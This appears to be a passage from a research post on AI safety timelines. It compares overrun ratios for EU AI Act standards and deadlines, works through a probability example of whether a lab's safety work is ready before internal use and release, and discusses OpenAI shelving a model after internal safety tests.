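- **Work transfers better in one direction.** Researchers who prepare for 2028 can change their plans if nothing has happened by then, whereas a project due in 2035 is no use in 2028. Community building is a partial exception, because nobody can compress ten years of it into one.
- **Probability is not the only weight.** If early scenarios have a 20 percent chance but an hour of work does three times as much good in them, they account for 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8), or 43 percent, of the total value.

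The second reply still leaves more than half the weight on later dates, so it also supports a mixture, though a different one. The first reply is stronger for technical safeguards than for laws or institutions.

Much of the disagreement goes away if each kind of safety work has its own deadline. Even if the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is only 20 percent, as Erdil estimates, a lab would be reckless to wait until 2030 to work on overseeing its research agents. Wide use will come later and its date is more uncertain, so people working on liability or insurance have more reason to prepare for a range of dates.

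### How late laws, standards and commitments run

These arguments mostly assume that safety work finishes on schedule. The outside view applies to safety work too, and the AI Act provides some dates for checking that assumption. The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, and the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The overrun ratios below count time from either the request for standards in May 2023 or the Act's entry into force in August 2024.

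| Item | Planned | Actual or current date | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First standard, on quality management | April 2025 | October 2026 | 1.8 |
| The other standards requested | April 2025 | Unfinished in October 2026 | More than 1.8 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 | 1.7 if the new date holds |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 1.3 if the new date holds |
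| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | August 2025 | 1.0 |

Most of these dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The starting date for the duties comes from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. They adopted the first standard in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Counting to the adoption date would lower the standard's ratio to about 1.7.

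An outside view would have helped here. Before any of the standards were ready, Smith expected adoption no earlier than 2026. Smith noted that European standards had been late before, that the committee was unusually large and diverse, and that some requirements had no existing state of the art to build on.

The standards bodies eventually sped up by shortening their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group for the six most delayed drafts and a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026. If a draft passes public consultation, the bodies can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition.

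The late standards then delayed the law. According to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the new dates should ensure that standards are ready before the duties begin. The delays in the table are therefore closer to one observation than to four. The postponement was also partly a political choice. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the EU's member governments, presents it as part of a campaign to simplify rules for business. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. In the meantime, companies had little certainty about which date to prepare for.

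Some duties under the EU AI Act were not delayed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amending law withdrew no duty already in force and added two bans. The duties for general-purpose models, which cover the large models that AI labs sell, began on schedule, and enforcement followed in August 2026. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These duties may have been on time partly because they relied on a code of practice for guidance instead of waiting for standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

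The delayed duties cover AI used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure, among other areas. Many large organisations are already scaling agents, so agents could be widely used in some of these areas before the duties apply in December 2027, even if the rest of the economy adopts them slowly.

Labs' own commitments are harder to score because they often tie a safeguard to an ability instead of a date. Anthropic's move to its third safety level in 2025, for example, depended on what its models could do. Slow adoption doesn't postpone this kind of commitment, because the lab has to finish the safeguard before its models gain the ability, which may happen sooner than forecasters expect.

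Security has fallen behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, but that schedule was an outside prediction, not a lab's promise. These two cases are too few to give a typical overrun ratio for labs.

### An example of readiness

Suppose safety work has a 40 percent chance of finishing on time, a 40 percent chance of taking 1.4 times as long as planned and a 20 percent chance of taking twice as long. These odds are invented, but they are more optimistic than the record of the AI Act's standards. Work planned for 12 months would take 12 months, about 17 months or 24 months.

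The lab plans to use its model internally from month 9 and promises to release it in month 15. If the release is punctual, the safety work is ready 40 percent of the time. If the release slips by the same odds, independently of the safety work, it comes in month 15, 21 or 30. The chance that the work is ready is then:

0.4 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%

The safety work takes 12 months even when it finishes on schedule, so it is never ready for internal use in month 9. A late release raises the chance that the work is ready before customers use the model, but not before the lab's own staff do. The only remedies are to start the safety work earlier, shorten it or postpone internal use.

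| Start of safety work | Ready for internal use in month 9 | Ready for a punctual release | Ready for a release that may slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 months earlier | 40% | 80% | 92% |
| 8 months earlier | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 15 months earlier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting three months earlier makes the lab much more likely to be ready for the release, but it is still more likely than not to begin internal use unprepared. The safety team would have to start 15 months before month 0 to be certain of being ready by month 9, possibly before anyone knew what the model could do. Starting that early runs into what Ord calls nearsightedness, because the team might prepare for the wrong model.

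The 68 percent chance assumes the two delays are independent. If a shortage of computing power stretched both schedules by the same factor, the safety work would always finish first, because its planned schedule is shorter. If competition kept the release on time while the tests ran late, the chance would fall back to 40 percent.

Internal use could slip as well, but it has fewer reasons to, as the punctual arrival of OpenAI's research intern suggests.

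### Releases that wait for safety work

A lab can also hold a release until its safety work is done. In the example, if the same odds of delay applied to the release, a lab that always did this would postpone the release further in 32 percent of cases, by just under four months on average. Averaged over all cases, the added delay would be only about five weeks.

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mowshowitz (November 2026) notes in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.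 Customers therefore got a new model perhaps a month later than planned, though a different one.

Safety requirements therefore contribute to the deployment lag and are also affected by it. A forecaster who expects stricter testing should predict later releases, and OpenAI (November 2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, confirms that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Records of ordinary IT projects include few delays of this kind. Driverless cars and medical devices are better precedents because their makers also had to satisfy safety regulators before releasing them to the public.

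Holding back a release protects customers, but the lab may keep using the model for its own research. If it does, its staff depend for longer on the security, alignment testing and oversight that had to be in place when internal use began.
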